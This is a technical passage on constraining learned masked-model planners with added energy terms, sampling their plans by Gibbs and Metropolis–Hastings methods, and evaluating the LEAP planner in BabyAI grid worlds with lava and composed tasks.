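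$$q(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{p(\text{permitted})} \text{ if } \tau \text{ is permitted, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A hard constraint produces the same distribution as sampling plans from the base planner and rejecting those that fail the check. Dai and Du describe this distribution as the base model conditioned on passing the check. Its KL divergence from the base planner is $-\log p(\text{permitted})$, which is 2.3 nats when 10% of base plans are permitted and 6.9 nats when 0.1% are.

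If the base planner gives permitted plans zero probability, the formula divides zero by zero and no such distribution exists. A soft constraint still returns a plan, but one that breaks the rule. With a yes-or-no energy, every available plan has the same factor $e^{-\lambda}$, which cancels, so the rule has no effect on what the agent does. A graded energy does better because a large weight favours the least severe violation.

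A probability of exactly zero is rare, since neural networks normally give every action at least a tiny probability. A more likely problem is a permitted set with a very small probability, such as one in a billion. An infinite weight gives that set all the probability, however strange its plans are. Those plans obey the rule, but no demonstration provides evidence that they will work. Sirigiri and colleagues say their own planner can return plans unlike anything in its training data when likely plans and acceptable plans don't overlap, and they regard this as unavoidable.

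When none of the four candidates passes, the planner of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues searches for up to ten more rounds. If that fails, it continues with its previous plan for at most three steps, then uses the candidate whose worst violation is smallest. In about 5% of control steps, the planner still had no acceptable plan after the extra rounds. None of these fallbacks guarantees safety. Other methods use projection, which moves a plan to the nearest one the rule permits.

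### Writing the constraint energy

The simplest constraint energy is an indicator, which is 0 for permitted plans and a large constant $C$ for the rest. Dai and Du show that indicators combine like statements in logic. For requirements $A$ and $B$, the sum $E_A + E_B$ is zero only for plans that satisfy both. To require at least one of them, such as passing through either of two doors, the designer can use a soft minimum:

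$$E_{A \text{ or } B} = -\log\left(e^{-E_A} + e^{-E_B}\right)$$

This differs from the smaller of the two energies by at most $\log 2$. Subtracting an energy expresses "not". Storey-Matsutani and Linares do this for spacecraft. They represent an obstacle as a field that is strongly negative at its centre and fades with distance, so subtracting the field raises the energy most at the obstacle's centre.

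In their lava experiments, Chen and colleagues assigned a large energy to any action that leads immediately into lava and zero to all others. Penalizing individual actions suits a search that redraws actions one at a time.

An indicator is flat on both sides of the boundary, so a plan deep inside a forbidden zone scores no worse than one that has nearly left it. A hinge penalty adds this information. Let $d(s_t)$ be the distance from state $s_t$ to the nearest obstacle, negative inside it, and let $d_{\text{safe}}$ be the required clearance:

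$$E_c(\tau) = \sum_t \max\left(0,\; d_{\text{safe}} - d(s_t)\right)^2$$

The energy is zero as long as the agent keeps a minimum distance from obstacles, and it rises the further the agent comes inside that distance. Sirigiri and colleagues apply a similar penalty to points sampled on the robot's surface. In some tests, they computed the distances from a map that treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot should pick up.

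Squaring the hinge penalty makes it smooth, which helps gradient-based methods, but the plan with the lowest combined energy still breaks the rule slightly. Suppose each centimetre of intrusion lowers the learned energy by $g$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the combined energy at a depth of $x$ centimetres is $-gx + \lambda x^2$, which is lowest at $x = g/(2\lambda)$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the intrusion but doesn't remove it. With an unsquared hinge, the combined energy is $-gx + \lambda x$, which is lowest at $x = 0$ once $\lambda$ exceeds $g$.

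Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a penalty that starts one millimetre before the boundary, is quadratic up to the boundary, and is linear beyond it. Once the weight exceeds the slope of the learned energy, a minimiser therefore stops inside that one-millimetre margin instead of crossing the boundary. But a small penalty also applies to permitted plans within a millimetre of the obstacle, so the odds among permitted plans no longer stay exactly the same.

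If a plan contains both states and actions, penalising only the states does not guarantee that the robot will avoid a forbidden zone. The search could move the predicted positions out of the zone without changing the actions, and the robot would still drive into it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the next position differs from the current position plus the commanded movement. They also penalise commands outside the range that the demonstrators used.

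#### Hazards that move

If the hazard moves, the energy has to depend on time as well as place. *G2DP* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds such an energy for a self-driving car. A separate network predicts 30 maps of the surroundings, one for each tenth of a second over the next three seconds. Each cell covers 25 by 25 cm and holds the probability that something will occupy it at that moment. The energy adds up a penalty for each of the car's planned positions, based on the map for the same moment. A plan that crosses a junction after another car has left it therefore has low energy, even if crossing a second earlier would cause a crash.

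The car covers about 190 cells at a time, and Yu and colleagues compared ways to combine the cells' values into one cost. On the main validation set of a driving simulator, the planner scored 86.3 with the average, 90.6 with the maximum, and 92.3 with the mean of the 15 highest values. They explain that many safe cells outweigh a collision at one corner in the average, whereas the maximum reacts to a prediction error in any single cell.

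#### Goals and learned costs

An added energy can also describe something to achieve. Du and colleagues' planner uses the squared distance to the goal, and they include a reward by subtracting it from the energy. A learned model can also supply the goal energy. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) uses the negative log-probability that a sequence of actions leads to the goal, according to a model trained to predict the future. Such an energy is informative only as far ahead as the model learned to predict. For more distant goals, it ranked the correct actions no better than chance.

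Increasing the weight affects goals and prohibitions differently. Many plans satisfy a prohibition perfectly and have zero energy, so even with a large weight the base planner still determines the choice among them. But some plan usually gets slightly closer to a goal, and a large weight favors it. Sirigiri and colleagues add a task cost to the constraint penalties and multiply the total by a single weight. They prove that, with large enough penalties, the probability that a plan misses the constraints or the best task cost by more than a chosen tolerance falls exponentially as this weight grows. In that limit, the demonstrations determine only which plans are possible, not which are preferable.

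### Scales and conflicts

Multiplying an energy by a weight raises the corresponding probability to that power, before normalisation. A weight of 2 squares the probabilities, so a preference of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines controllers, such as one for reaching a target and one for avoiding obstacles, by raising each one's distribution to its own power and multiplying the results. For a minimiser, only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every term by the same positive number leaves the best plan unchanged. For a sampler, multiplying every term by a number greater than 1 lowers the temperature.

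Learned and hand-written terms may also use different coordinates. Networks often work with actions rescaled to a standard range, while a hand-written cost may be in metres. *PoCo* (2024), which combines separately trained robot policies, converts between the two with a fixed linear transformation and then applies a scalar weight. It describes the result as approximate.

Even with compatible units, terms can favour different plans. Yu and colleagues use a cost function that is a weighted average of predicted occupancy and a map that favours progress along the route. The best weight on occupancy was 0.95. With a weight of 1, which removes the progress term, the car braked too much and other cars hit it from behind. In these tests, the other cars replayed recorded movements and couldn't react, which probably makes sudden braking look worse than it would be on a road. The problem is still general,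 because standing still is an easy way to keep predicted occupancy low, so the cost function needs another term that rewards movement.

An overall scale of 0.5 on their cost worked best on difficult scenarios. A scale of 0.2 was too weak to correct unsafe plans reliably, and 0.8 or more tended to lower the score.

Two constraints can also conflict. Suppose an agent has to stay 1 metre from both walls of a corridor 1.5 metres wide. If the constraints are hard, no plan satisfies both, so the designer finds out that something is wrong. If they are squared hinges with equal weights, the agent goes down the middle, 75 cm from each wall, which breaks both rules. With three times the weight on the left wall, the agent keeps 87.5 cm from it and 62.5 cm from the right one. In both weighted cases the lowest combined energy is above zero, but a program that only compares plans with each other won't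 detect the conflict.

### Adding two learned planners

When the added term is the learned energy of a second planner, the sum $E_1 + E_2$ corresponds to the product $p_1 p_2$, which favours plans that are likely under both planners. Besides their maze and pick-up planners, Chen and colleagues combined two planners that each had information about only half of the obstacles.

A hand-written lava energy describes only the lava, while a learned planner's energy also reflects everything else its demonstrators tended to do. Adding the energies of two planners that learned the same habits therefore counts those habits twice.

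Suppose demonstrators take the left corridor 80% of the time out of habit, and neither task depends on the corridor. Both planners then assign left a probability of 80%. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.64 for left and 0.04 for right, or 94% and 6% after rescaling. A third planner would raise left further, to 98.5%, even though there is still no new reason to go left.

Dai and Du derive the correction from Bayes' rule. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of plans in general, with energy $E_0$, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the distributions of plans that meet the first and the second condition. If the two conditions are independent once the plan is known, then

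$$p(\tau \mid \text{both}) \propto p_0(\tau)\,\frac{p_1(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}\,\frac{p_2(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}, \qquad E(\tau) = E_1(\tau) + E_2(\tau) - E_0(\tau)$$

Each ratio contains only what is specific to one condition, and the shared part is counted once. In the corridor example, dividing by $p_0$ returns the probability of going left to 80%.

The double counting can also change which plan is best. Going left has a shared energy of 0, and going right has a shared energy of log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose the first task now adds 2 to the energy of going left. The correct totals are 2 for left and 1.39 for right, so going right is better. The plain sum counts the shared energy twice and gives 2 for left and 2.77 for right, which makes going left look better.

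Subtracting $E_0$ requires a third model, trained on demonstrations without regard to the task. Without one, the designer could average the two energies, which counts the shared part once but gives each task only half its proper weight. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* avoids the problem because each of its goal energies measures only how probable the goal is given the actions. The designer can therefore add several of them and then add the prior over actions once.

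Chen and colleagues use the plain sum of the energies, assuming the tasks are independent. The independence that Bayes' rule needs is easy to satisfy, because it holds whenever the plan determines whether each condition is met. Even then, the shared habits must still be subtracted. LEAP's energies are also pseudo-likelihoods, so their sum may not match a product of the demonstrators' distributions. Dai and Du recommend treating such a sum as an objective to minimise.

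The formula also works only if each planner is accurate for the combined plan. The pick-up planner was trained in a single room, so its energy for a route through several rooms is an extrapolation. If that energy is wrong, no choice of weights can correct it.

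## Gibbs sampling for plans under the combined energy

A planner has too many possible plans to score them all, so with Gibbs sampling it scores only a few. The method starts from one plan and repeatedly redraws one action at a time, keeping the others fixed. It suits a masked sequence model because the model's predictions are the probabilities used in each redraw.

A constraint energy changes only how the sampler draws the new action. In each update, the sampler

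1. hides the action at one position $t$;
2. runs the network once to get a probability for every candidate action at that position;
3. puts each candidate into the plan, predicts the resulting states with the transition model and computes the constraint energy;
4. multiplies each probability by $\exp(-\lambda E_c)$, divides by the total, and draws an action.

The probability of drawing candidate $a$ is therefore

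$$\frac{p_\theta(a \mid a_{-t}, c)\,\exp(-\lambda E_c(a, a_{-t}))}{\sum_b p_\theta(b \mid a_{-t}, c)\,\exp(-\lambda E_c(b, a_{-t}))}$$

where $E_c(a, a_{-t})$ is the constraint energy of the whole plan with $a$ at position $t$. The sampler then moves to another position and repeats.

Chen and colleagues start LEAP with every future action masked. They use 10 iterations for plans of 5 actions, 30 for plans of 10 and 50 for plans of 15. LEAP was trained with only one action masked at a time, so it extrapolates in the first few updates, when most of the plan is still masked. If each iteration filled one position at random, ten iterations would leave at least one of five actions masked 48% of the time. The sampler therefore has to go through the positions in turn or fill several at once, which LEAP's algorithm allows. *Adaptformer* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2024) uses the same loop in a later planner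 but redraws predicted states along with the actions.

Each update requires one pass through the network and one constraint check per candidate action, and each check simulates the plan from the changed action onwards. For a 15-action plan, 50 updates with three candidates each take 50 passes and 150 checks. That is 3.3 passes for each action the agent carries out, compared with one for a network that generates its plan from left to right. In Atari, where the agent plans again after every action, each action takes 10 or 30 passes, depending on the game.

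When the sampler redraws a step, the constraint energy has to cover the consequences for the rest of the plan. Checking only the redrawn step would take less computation, but it can miss violations. In the two-step lava example, the first step never enters the pit, so a check on that step alone would leave L and R equally likely, whatever the second step was. Even with an infinite penalty on the second step, a sampler that stopped after a random update would return a plan into the lava 25% of the time.

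### When the sampler converges

Suppose that the network's predictions are all conditionals of a single distribution $p$. The target distribution $q(\tau)$ is proportional to $p(\tau)\exp(-\lambda E_c(\tau))$, so with every action but one held fixed,

$$q(a \mid a_{-t}) \propto p(a \mid a_{-t})\,\exp(-\lambda E_c(a, a_{-t}))$$

The sampler draws from the distribution $q$. If the plan was a random draw from $q$ before the update, it is still one afterwards.

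To reach $q$ from some other start, the sampler must also be able to get from any plan to any other through single-action changes that each have positive probability. Sana and colleagues prove that if every conditional probability is positive and the sampler picks positions at random, the updates leave exactly one distribution unchanged, and the sampler approaches it from every start. A network that gives every action a positive probability meets the positivity condition for any finite $\lambda$.

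The condition fails for the 80/20 demonstrations, which all go either LL or RR. A network that matched them perfectly would give zero probability to LR and RL. Because the sampler changes one action at a time, it would stay on whichever route it started with.

### Crossing the lava one action at a time

Convergence can also be possible but very slow. In the lava example, where LR and RL end in the pit, suppose the current plan is LL and the sampler redraws the first action. The base planner gives L and R equal probability, so after the constraint factor the probability of drawing R is

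$$\varepsilon = \frac{e^{-\lambda}}{1 + e^{-\lambda}}$$

or 0.67% at $\lambda = 5$. The same holds for the second action. The only way from LL to RR is through a forbidden plan, and from there the next update is as likely to lead back to LL as on to RR.

Let $h$ be the average number of updates needed to get from LL to RR, and $g$ the average number from a forbidden plan. Then

$$h = 1 + (1-\varepsilon)h + \varepsilon g, \qquad g = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon)h + \varepsilon g$$

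and solving the two equations gives

$$h = \frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} = 2\left(e^{\lambda} + 2 + e^{-\lambda}\right)$$

| Constraint weight λ | Forbidden plans under q | Average updates from LL to RR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 19 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 301 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 44,057 |
| Infinite | 0% | never |

In this example, $\varepsilon$ is also the share of forbidden plans under $q$, so halving the violation rate roughly doubles the crossing time. With a hard constraint, LL and RR are both permitted and equally probable, but a sampler that starts at one never reaches the other. A run of 50 updates from LL has about a 15% chance of reaching RR at $\lambda = 5$ and about a 0.1% chance at $\lambda = 10$.

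The slow move from LL to RR doesn't matter if LL is as good as RR and the agent needs only one plan, but it does matter when RR is better. Even if the base planner made RR fifty times as probable as each of the other three plans, the sampler would still take about 300 updates to reach it from LL at $\lambda = 5$, because leaving LL is the slow step.

Longer plans can need several changes at once. To pass an obstacle on the right instead of the left, an agent has to reverse its turns. Reversing only one turn rotates the rest of the route, which may then run into a wall or the lava.

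Sana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that leaving a group of sequences always requires replacing a symbol with one whose score is at least $\Delta$ lower. Then, with $V$ possible symbols and temperature 1, the chance of leaving the group in any one update is at most $Ve^{-\Delta}$. In the lava example, the constraint creates a gap of $\Delta = \lambda$ around LL.

They also give a condition for fast sampling, based on how far a change at one position can shift the prediction at another. For each position they add up the influence of all the others, and $\alpha$ is the largest of these sums. If $\alpha$ is below 1, a plan of $T$ actions comes within a distance $\delta$ of its limiting distribution after at most

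$$\frac{T}{1-\alpha}\left(\log T + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

updates. For 15 actions, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$, that is about 123 updates. A strict constraint ties actions together and so raises $\alpha$, which is already 0.987 in the lava example at $\lambda = 5$.

Sampling can also stall without any added constraint. The same researchers ran 30 samplers on BERT for 10,000 updates each and found 17 traps, in which the text barely changed for an average of 671 updates. The longest trap was a row of 15 full stops that lasted 4,950 updates. In 13 of the traps, at least one word was not the network's top prediction for its position, but the surrounding words were so predictable that the text still barely changed.

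The plans in which LEAP turns on the spot may be traps of this kind. In their tests for *Adaptformer*, Karthikeyan and Pant replaced each turn with a random action 20% of the time. LEAP's success rate rose from 88% to 95% in a single room, apparently because the random actions interrupted the stalling, but fell from 37% to 26% in a larger maze. They made the replacements after planning, so we can't tell from these results whether the learned energy or the sampler caused the stalling.

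### Larger changes, gradual weights and fresh starts

The most direct remedy is to redraw several actions together in a block update. If the sampler redraws both actions of the lava example from their joint distribution, it goes from LL to RR about half the time, so the crossing takes two updates on average instead of 301 or 44,057. Block updates also work under a hard constraint.

The amount of computation grows quickly with block size. With three moves, there are 9 combinations for two actions and 243 for five, and each needs its own constraint check. The network must also supply a joint probability for each combination. It could predict the first hidden action, then the second given each possible first action, and so on, but five actions would take 121 passes, and LEAP would be extrapolating in most of them.

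Predicting all the hidden actions in a single pass takes much less compute but gives a different distribution. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* proves that a transformer used this way can only draw the positions independently, given the current sequence. Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, describes the consequence for text, where words filled in together can clash and, if they stay, later predictions build on the clash. With the 80/20 demonstrations, independent draws would mix L and R 32% of the time, although no demonstrator ever did.

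Another shortcut is to redraw all the actions at once, each given the old values of the others. In the lava example, this turns LR into RL almost every time, because each new action matches the old value of the other. The next update turns RL back into LR. Even if the sampler starts at the safe plan LL, about 47% of its plans enter the lava after 100 updates at $\lambda = 5$, compared with 0.7% under $q$. In the long run, the share is 50% for any finite $\lambda$.

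*Promises and Pitfalls* studies the same failure in a model where the positions in a cluster are much more likely to share one value than to differ. Under the paper's conditions, joint redrawing is very likely to reach the better value in one step, while simultaneous independent updates stay at the worse one. The proof guarantees with 90% probability that the independent sampler stays stuck for 1,000 updates only if the cluster has at least 93 positions. LEAP's plans are much shorter, so the two-step example is more relevant to them.

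#### Raising the weight gradually

Annealing starts with a weak constraint and strengthens it during the run. In the lava example, 20 updates at $\lambda = 1$ make LL and RR almost equally likely, wherever the sampler began. One more update at $\lambda = 10$ then repairs nearly all the plans that still end in the lava. These 21 updates produce almost the same mixture of plans as $q$, whereas a single crossing between LL and RR at a constant $\lambda = 10$ takes 44,057 updates on average.

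In longer plans, one update can't repair everything, so the weight has to rise slowly. The early updates also produce plans that the agent will never use. And the final mixture can be wrong, because the sampler may settle on one side while forbidden plans still have significant probability. Suppose the right side has three permitted plans and the left has one permitted plan and ten forbidden ones, all equally probable under the base planner. At $\lambda = 1$ the left side has 61% of the probability but only 25% of the permitted plans. If the sampler can no longer switch sides once the weight rises, 61% of runs end on the left.

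Annealing can also lower the temperature of the combined energy, which directs the search towards the best plan. Goyal and colleagues did this for German–English translation, with a correction described below. Their translations scored 29.74 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with human translations, compared with 30.18 for a model that translates from left to right.

#### Starting again

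Restarting the sampler from a fully masked plan avoids the crossing. In the two-step plan, the sampler fills the first action with L or R at random, then draws a matching second action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. After these two updates the plan is an exact draw from $q$, and about half of all runs end at RR. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, but they can run in parallel.

This only works so well because the example is symmetric. Suppose the base planner gives L and R equal probability as the first action, but follows L with another L 10% of the time and R with another R 90% of the time. Among the permitted plans, LL should then have probability 10% and RR 90%. A sampler that picks the first action without looking ahead, then rules out second actions that lead into the lava, gives each plan 50%. Restarts return plans in proportion to how easily the sampler reaches them,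 which needn't match $q$.

In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) correct this bias for text that must follow a grammar. They generate a whole new text, compare its probability with that of the current one, and accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. In the example above, the rule accepts every move from LL to RR but only one in nine from RR to LL, which restores the 10/90 split. After ten steps on one set of formal-language problems, restarting reduced the measured divergence from the target by a factor of 5.07 compared with generating once, while redrawing from a random point onwards reduced it by a factor of 2.11. Restarting therefore worked better for their language model than revising part of a text, which is encouraging for cases where a planner can be run several times.

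### Correcting contradictory predictions

So far we have assumed that the network's predictions are all conditionals of a single distribution, but a masked model's predictions are usually inconsistent with one another. A larger network doesn't solve the problem, since Young and colleagues found inconsistencies in models ranging from BERT-base to the 20-billion-parameter UL2.

The sampler still has a limiting distribution if all its probabilities are positive and it picks positions at random, but that distribution is no longer $q$. In the example from Goyal and colleagues, the second step predicts the first almost perfectly, but the first doesn't help to predict the second. Without a constraint, the share of plans that mix L and R depends on which step the sampler updated last. It is 1% if that was the first step and 50% if it was the second.

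The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm corrects this by treating the network's draw as a proposal that it can reject. Let $E$ be the combined energy and $r(\tau' \mid \tau)$ the probability of proposing plan $\tau'$ from the current plan $\tau$. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-E(\tau')}\, r(\tau \mid \tau')}{e^{-E(\tau)}\, r(\tau' \mid \tau)}\right)$$

and otherwise keeps $\tau$. The energies favour better plans, and the ratio of proposal probabilities compensates for plans that the sampler proposes too often. As in any comparison of two plans, $Z$ cancels. If every plan remains reachable, the sampler converges to the distribution that $E$ defines, even if the network contradicts itself.

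The formula becomes simpler for LEAP's pseudo-likelihood energy. If the proposal already includes the constraint factor, that factor cancels, and so does the network's prediction for the changed position $t$. What remains is

$$\min\left(1,\; \prod_{s \neq t} \frac{p_\theta(a_s \mid a'_{-s}, c)}{p_\theta(a_s \mid a_{-s}, c)}\right)$$

where $a'$ is the plan with the new action. The sampler drew the new action because it fitted the others, and the product now tests whether the others still fit the new action. In Goyal and colleagues' example, a proposal to change LL to LR passes with probability 1/99, while the reverse change always passes. In the long run 1% of plans mix L and R, whichever step the sampler updates last.

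The correction requires the network to predict every other action again, so an update takes about $T$ network passes instead of one, and a sweep over all $T$ positions takes about $T^2$ instead of $T$. For a 15-action plan, fifty updates take about 750 passes instead of 50. The passes within one update can run in parallel, but the updates have to run one after another.

#### The test on translation

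Goyal and colleagues tested the correction on translation, not on plans. For German to English, uncorrected Gibbs sampling had a BLEU score of 9.03, while the corrected version, with the pseudo-likelihood energy, scored 24.74. Both began with the same sequences, but the uncorrected sampler got worse as it ran, and its average energy was nearly three times that of the corrected sampler.

Unlikely draws seem to have caused much of the damage. With each draw limited to the most likely words that together had 90% of the probability, the scores were 23.25 without the correction and 27.35 with it. LEAP has far fewer options at each position, so unlikely draws probably do less damage there. It uses the uncorrected sampler, and its success rate in a BabyAI room rose with more iterations.

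Rejections also slow the sampler. The corrected version changed a word in only 11% of updates, compared with 36% for the uncorrected one. Goyal and colleagues therefore proposed changing several words at once, starting with large blocks and shrinking them during the run. With this method, 41% of updates changed something, and the BLEU score rose to 26.78. Block updates without the correction still scored only 9.03 BLEU.

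#### What the correction aims at

With the Metropolis–Hastings correction, the sampler converges to the distribution defined by the pseudo-likelihood energy, which is not always the better target. In an example from Torroba Hennigen and Kim, LL has a probability of 97% and the other three plans have 1% each. If a network predicts the conditionals perfectly, they don't contradict each other, and plain Gibbs sampling recovers the true distribution. The corrected sampler instead converges to a distorted one in which RR has 20%. If a new rule forbids LL, plain sampling leaves the other three plans equally likely, but the energy gives RR 96%. The correction is worthwhile when the network's contradictions do more harm than the distortion in the energy, but both are hard to measure for planners.

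*Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers* (2026), which also concerns text, uses a simpler rule that accepts a new word only if it is at least as probable in its position as the old one. Without the rule, block updates at high temperature sometimes inserted an unlikely word that spoiled the context for its neighbours, and the text could drift into repetition. The rule prevented this collapse at every temperature and number of steps tested, but made the text slightly less fluent in settings where the plain sampler was already stable. A sampler that uses this rule also no longer converges to $q$. In the lava example it would reject every move out of LL, just as a hard constraint does.

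### Permitted plans and good coverage

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues separate two properties of a constrained sampler: every sample satisfies the constraint, and the samples converge to the right distribution.

A hard mask provides the first property by setting the probability of every candidate that would make the plan forbidden to zero. The sampler draws from the remaining candidates. If the current plan is permitted, its present action is always among them, so the sampler always has a candidate to draw, and the mask ensures that the new plan is permitted too. By induction, every later plan is permitted. The Metropolis–Hastings correction preserves this property because a rejection keeps the current plan, which is already permitted.

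The guarantee depends only on the constraint check and the starting plan, not on the quality of the network. It holds even if the network's predictions are contradictory or completely random, as long as they give each action some probability, and even if the sampler stops after three updates. With a finite $\lambda$, however, a forbidden plan is always possible, and its probability depends on the network.

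But a sampler that stays at LL forever satisfies the guarantee and never finds RR. To converge to the right proportions of permitted plans, a sampler needs suitable predictions or a correction, a route between any two permitted plans that avoids the forbidden ones, and enough updates. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues ensure that such a route exists by giving every step some chance of restarting from scratch. A planner can do the same, or include block updates large enough to jump across the lava. A designer can also start one run at LL and another at RR and check whether they produce the same mixture of plans. A lasting difference shows that the runs were too short or cannot cross between the two, though agreement doesn't prove convergence.

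The guarantee also requires the sampler to start from a permitted plan, and a fully masked plan is not one. Suppose a second pit opens on the right, where RR ends, so that only LL is safe. If the sampler fills the first blank with R, both second actions are forbidden and it has nothing to draw. One solution is to search with a finite weight until the sampler finds a permitted plan, and only then apply the hard mask. Another is to start from a plan known to be safe, such as turning on the spot, although the sampler may then have trouble reaching a useful one.

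This step is easier for grammars, because a program can check whether a partial text can still be completed validly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use such a program to make every text valid from the start. Generating texts without this check and rejecting the invalid ones would have been impractical, since only 2 of 500 test files from a language model satisfied one of their grammars.

### Why no sampler can always find a permitted plan quickly

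Finding a first permitted plan can be extremely hard in general, even if checking a plan is easy. The standard way to show this is to write a known hard problem as a planning problem.

Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A clause is a short list of conditions, such as "variable 1 is true, or variable 4 is false, or variable 7 is true", and it is satisfied if at least one of them holds. This becomes a planning problem if the agent takes one step for each variable, with L for true and R for false. The constraint energy is the number of clauses that the plan fails, and a plan is permitted if this number is zero, so the permitted plans are exactly the solutions to the formula.

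The two-step lava example has this form. Its clauses are "L first or R second" and "R first or L second", and only LL and RR satisfy both. Fast methods exist for formulas with two conditions per clause, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With three conditions per clause, the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

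Suppose a sampler could quickly find a permitted plan whenever one existed. We could run it on the plan version of any formula and check the result. If it returned a permitted plan within its time limit, the formula would have a solution; otherwise, it would have none. This would solve satisfiability quickly and prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. A sampler that succeeded only half the time would still give a fast randomised method for every NP problem, which they also consider very unlikely.

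The argument applies to any sampler, so a better network, block updates or annealing can't avoid it. It is consistent with convergence, because a sampler with a finite $\lambda$ eventually finds a permitted plan, but the time this takes may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. A hard mask doesn't help, since its guarantee applies only once the sampler has a permitted plan.

This describes the worst case, and many planning problems are much easier. In a 19 by 19 maze with fixed lava, the agent can be in at most 1,444 situations, one for each combination of cell and direction. Breadth-first search, which explores situations reachable in one step, then two, and so on, finds a safe route almost immediately if one exists. The difficulty comes from rules that depend on what the agent did earlier, such as "use the north door only if you took the left corridor". The search then has to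 keep track of those choices, and thirty yes-or-no choices multiply the number of situations by up to a billion.

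## Tests in grid worlds with lava, mazes and combined tasks

Chen and colleagues tested LEAP in seven BabyAI worlds. The smallest is a single room of 7 by 7 cells with five obstacles, and the largest is a 19 by 19 maze of nine rooms. In three of the worlds the agent can pick up, drop and open things as well as move. The agent gets a reward only for completing the whole instruction. The network received 500 demonstrations per world and, where possible, the coordinates of the goal.

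LEAP had a higher success rate than six other methods in all seven worlds. Its success rate ranged from 95% in an 8 by 8 room to 33% for visiting several objects in order. Two of the other methods, Decision Transformer and Implicit Q-Learning, were also included in the lava test. Decision Transformer generates actions in sequence and never revises an earlier one. Implicit Q-Learning chooses actions by estimating how much future reward follows each one. MOPO, which learns partly from experience generated by a learned model of the world, came within four percentage points of LEAP in three worlds.

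LEAP also worked with some noise in its demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues replaced a quarter of the demonstrated actions with random ones, success in three worlds fell by at most two points. This is plausible for masked training, because the good action is still the most common one in its context.

### Lava on the way to the goal

For the lava test, Chen and colleagues added lethal cells that were absent from the planner's training. The easy version placed up to two on the way to the goal in an 8 by 8 world, and the medium version placed up to five. The hard version used a maze, where lava can easily block a narrow passage. The table also includes their results without lava in an 8 by 8 room and a 10 by 10 maze. These are only a rough baseline, since the lava worlds were modified versions.

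| World | LEAP | Decision Transformer | Implicit Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, no lava | 95.0% | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| Room, up to 2 lava cells | 92.0% | 68.0% | 90.5% |
| Room, up to 5 lava cells | 64.5% | 20.0% | 52.0% |
| Maze, no lava | 62.5% | 46.5% | 52.5% |
| Maze with lava | 54.5% | 48.0% | 44.0% |

LEAP came first in every test, but some of its leads could be due to chance. All the lava results are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 trials each. If there were 200 trials, chance could easily explain LEAP's lead of 1.5 points over Implicit Q-Learning in the easy test, and it may also explain the lead of 6.5 points over Decision Transformer in the maze. The lead in the medium test is probably real.

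Much of the lead may also come from the base planner rather than from how LEAP handles lava. LEAP was already 31.5 points ahead of Decision Transformer in the room without lava and 16 points ahead in the maze. With lava, the gap widened only in the medium test. LEAP's lead over Implicit Q-Learning shrank in both lava rooms and stayed about the same in the maze.

### What the lava test measured

LEAP first made its plan without information about the lava. The constraint energy then corrected the scores, penalising only an immediate action that led into lava. This was a narrower test than searching for whole plans with a low combined energy. To keep the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues removed the same actions from the options available to the two competing methods.

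Suppose the agent faces east, with lava in the next cell and the goal a few cells beyond it. The correction rules out "forward", so the agent turns left. The next plan also ignores the lava, so it may well begin with a right turn that puts the agent back where it started. An energy for the whole plan could break this loop during planning. The actions "left, forward, right, forward, forward" take the agent past the lava, and they would have lower total energy than the direct route once the lava penalty exceeded the difference in learned energy. The agent can also escape the loop under the narrower rule, and Chen and colleagues show a medium-level run in which it goes up and around the lava, but the detour then has to come from the base planner. A rule about the next action also can't exclude a dead end several steps later.

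The only measure was how often the agent reached the goal, so a failure could mean that the agent died in the lava, went round in circles or ran out of time. Because lava is lethal, every successful run avoided it, which means LEAP entered lava in at most 8% of easy runs, 35.5% of medium runs and 45.5% of maze runs. The true rates may be far lower. If LEAP and the other planners checked every action just before taking it, a large enough penalty would have kept them all out of the lava. The experiment would then compare how well three planners find detours when a filter blocks moves into lava. If LEAP corrected only the first of its five planned actions and then carried out all five, as it usually does in rooms of this size, a later action could still have been fatal.

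Three more runs would have helped: LEAP in the same worlds with no constraint energy, LEAP with whole-plan rejection, and LEAP with the whole-plan energy inside every Gibbs update. Without them, the lava test is reasonable evidence that a frozen planner can adapt to a rule about its next move, but weak evidence for sampling whole plans under the combined energy.

### Combining two planners

The composition tests are closer to a search under a summed energy, because LEAP added two trained planners' predictions during the search. In the easy test, each planner saw only half of the obstacles. The combined planner reached the goal in 83.5% of trials, compared with 58.0% for Decision Transformer and 42.5% for Implicit Q-Learning. In the example Chen and colleagues illustrate, the combined planner avoided every obstacle, including one that the first planner couldn't see and that would have blocked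 its path.

The plain sum counts the planners' shared preference for short routes twice, but that probably did little harm here because the task calls for a short route.

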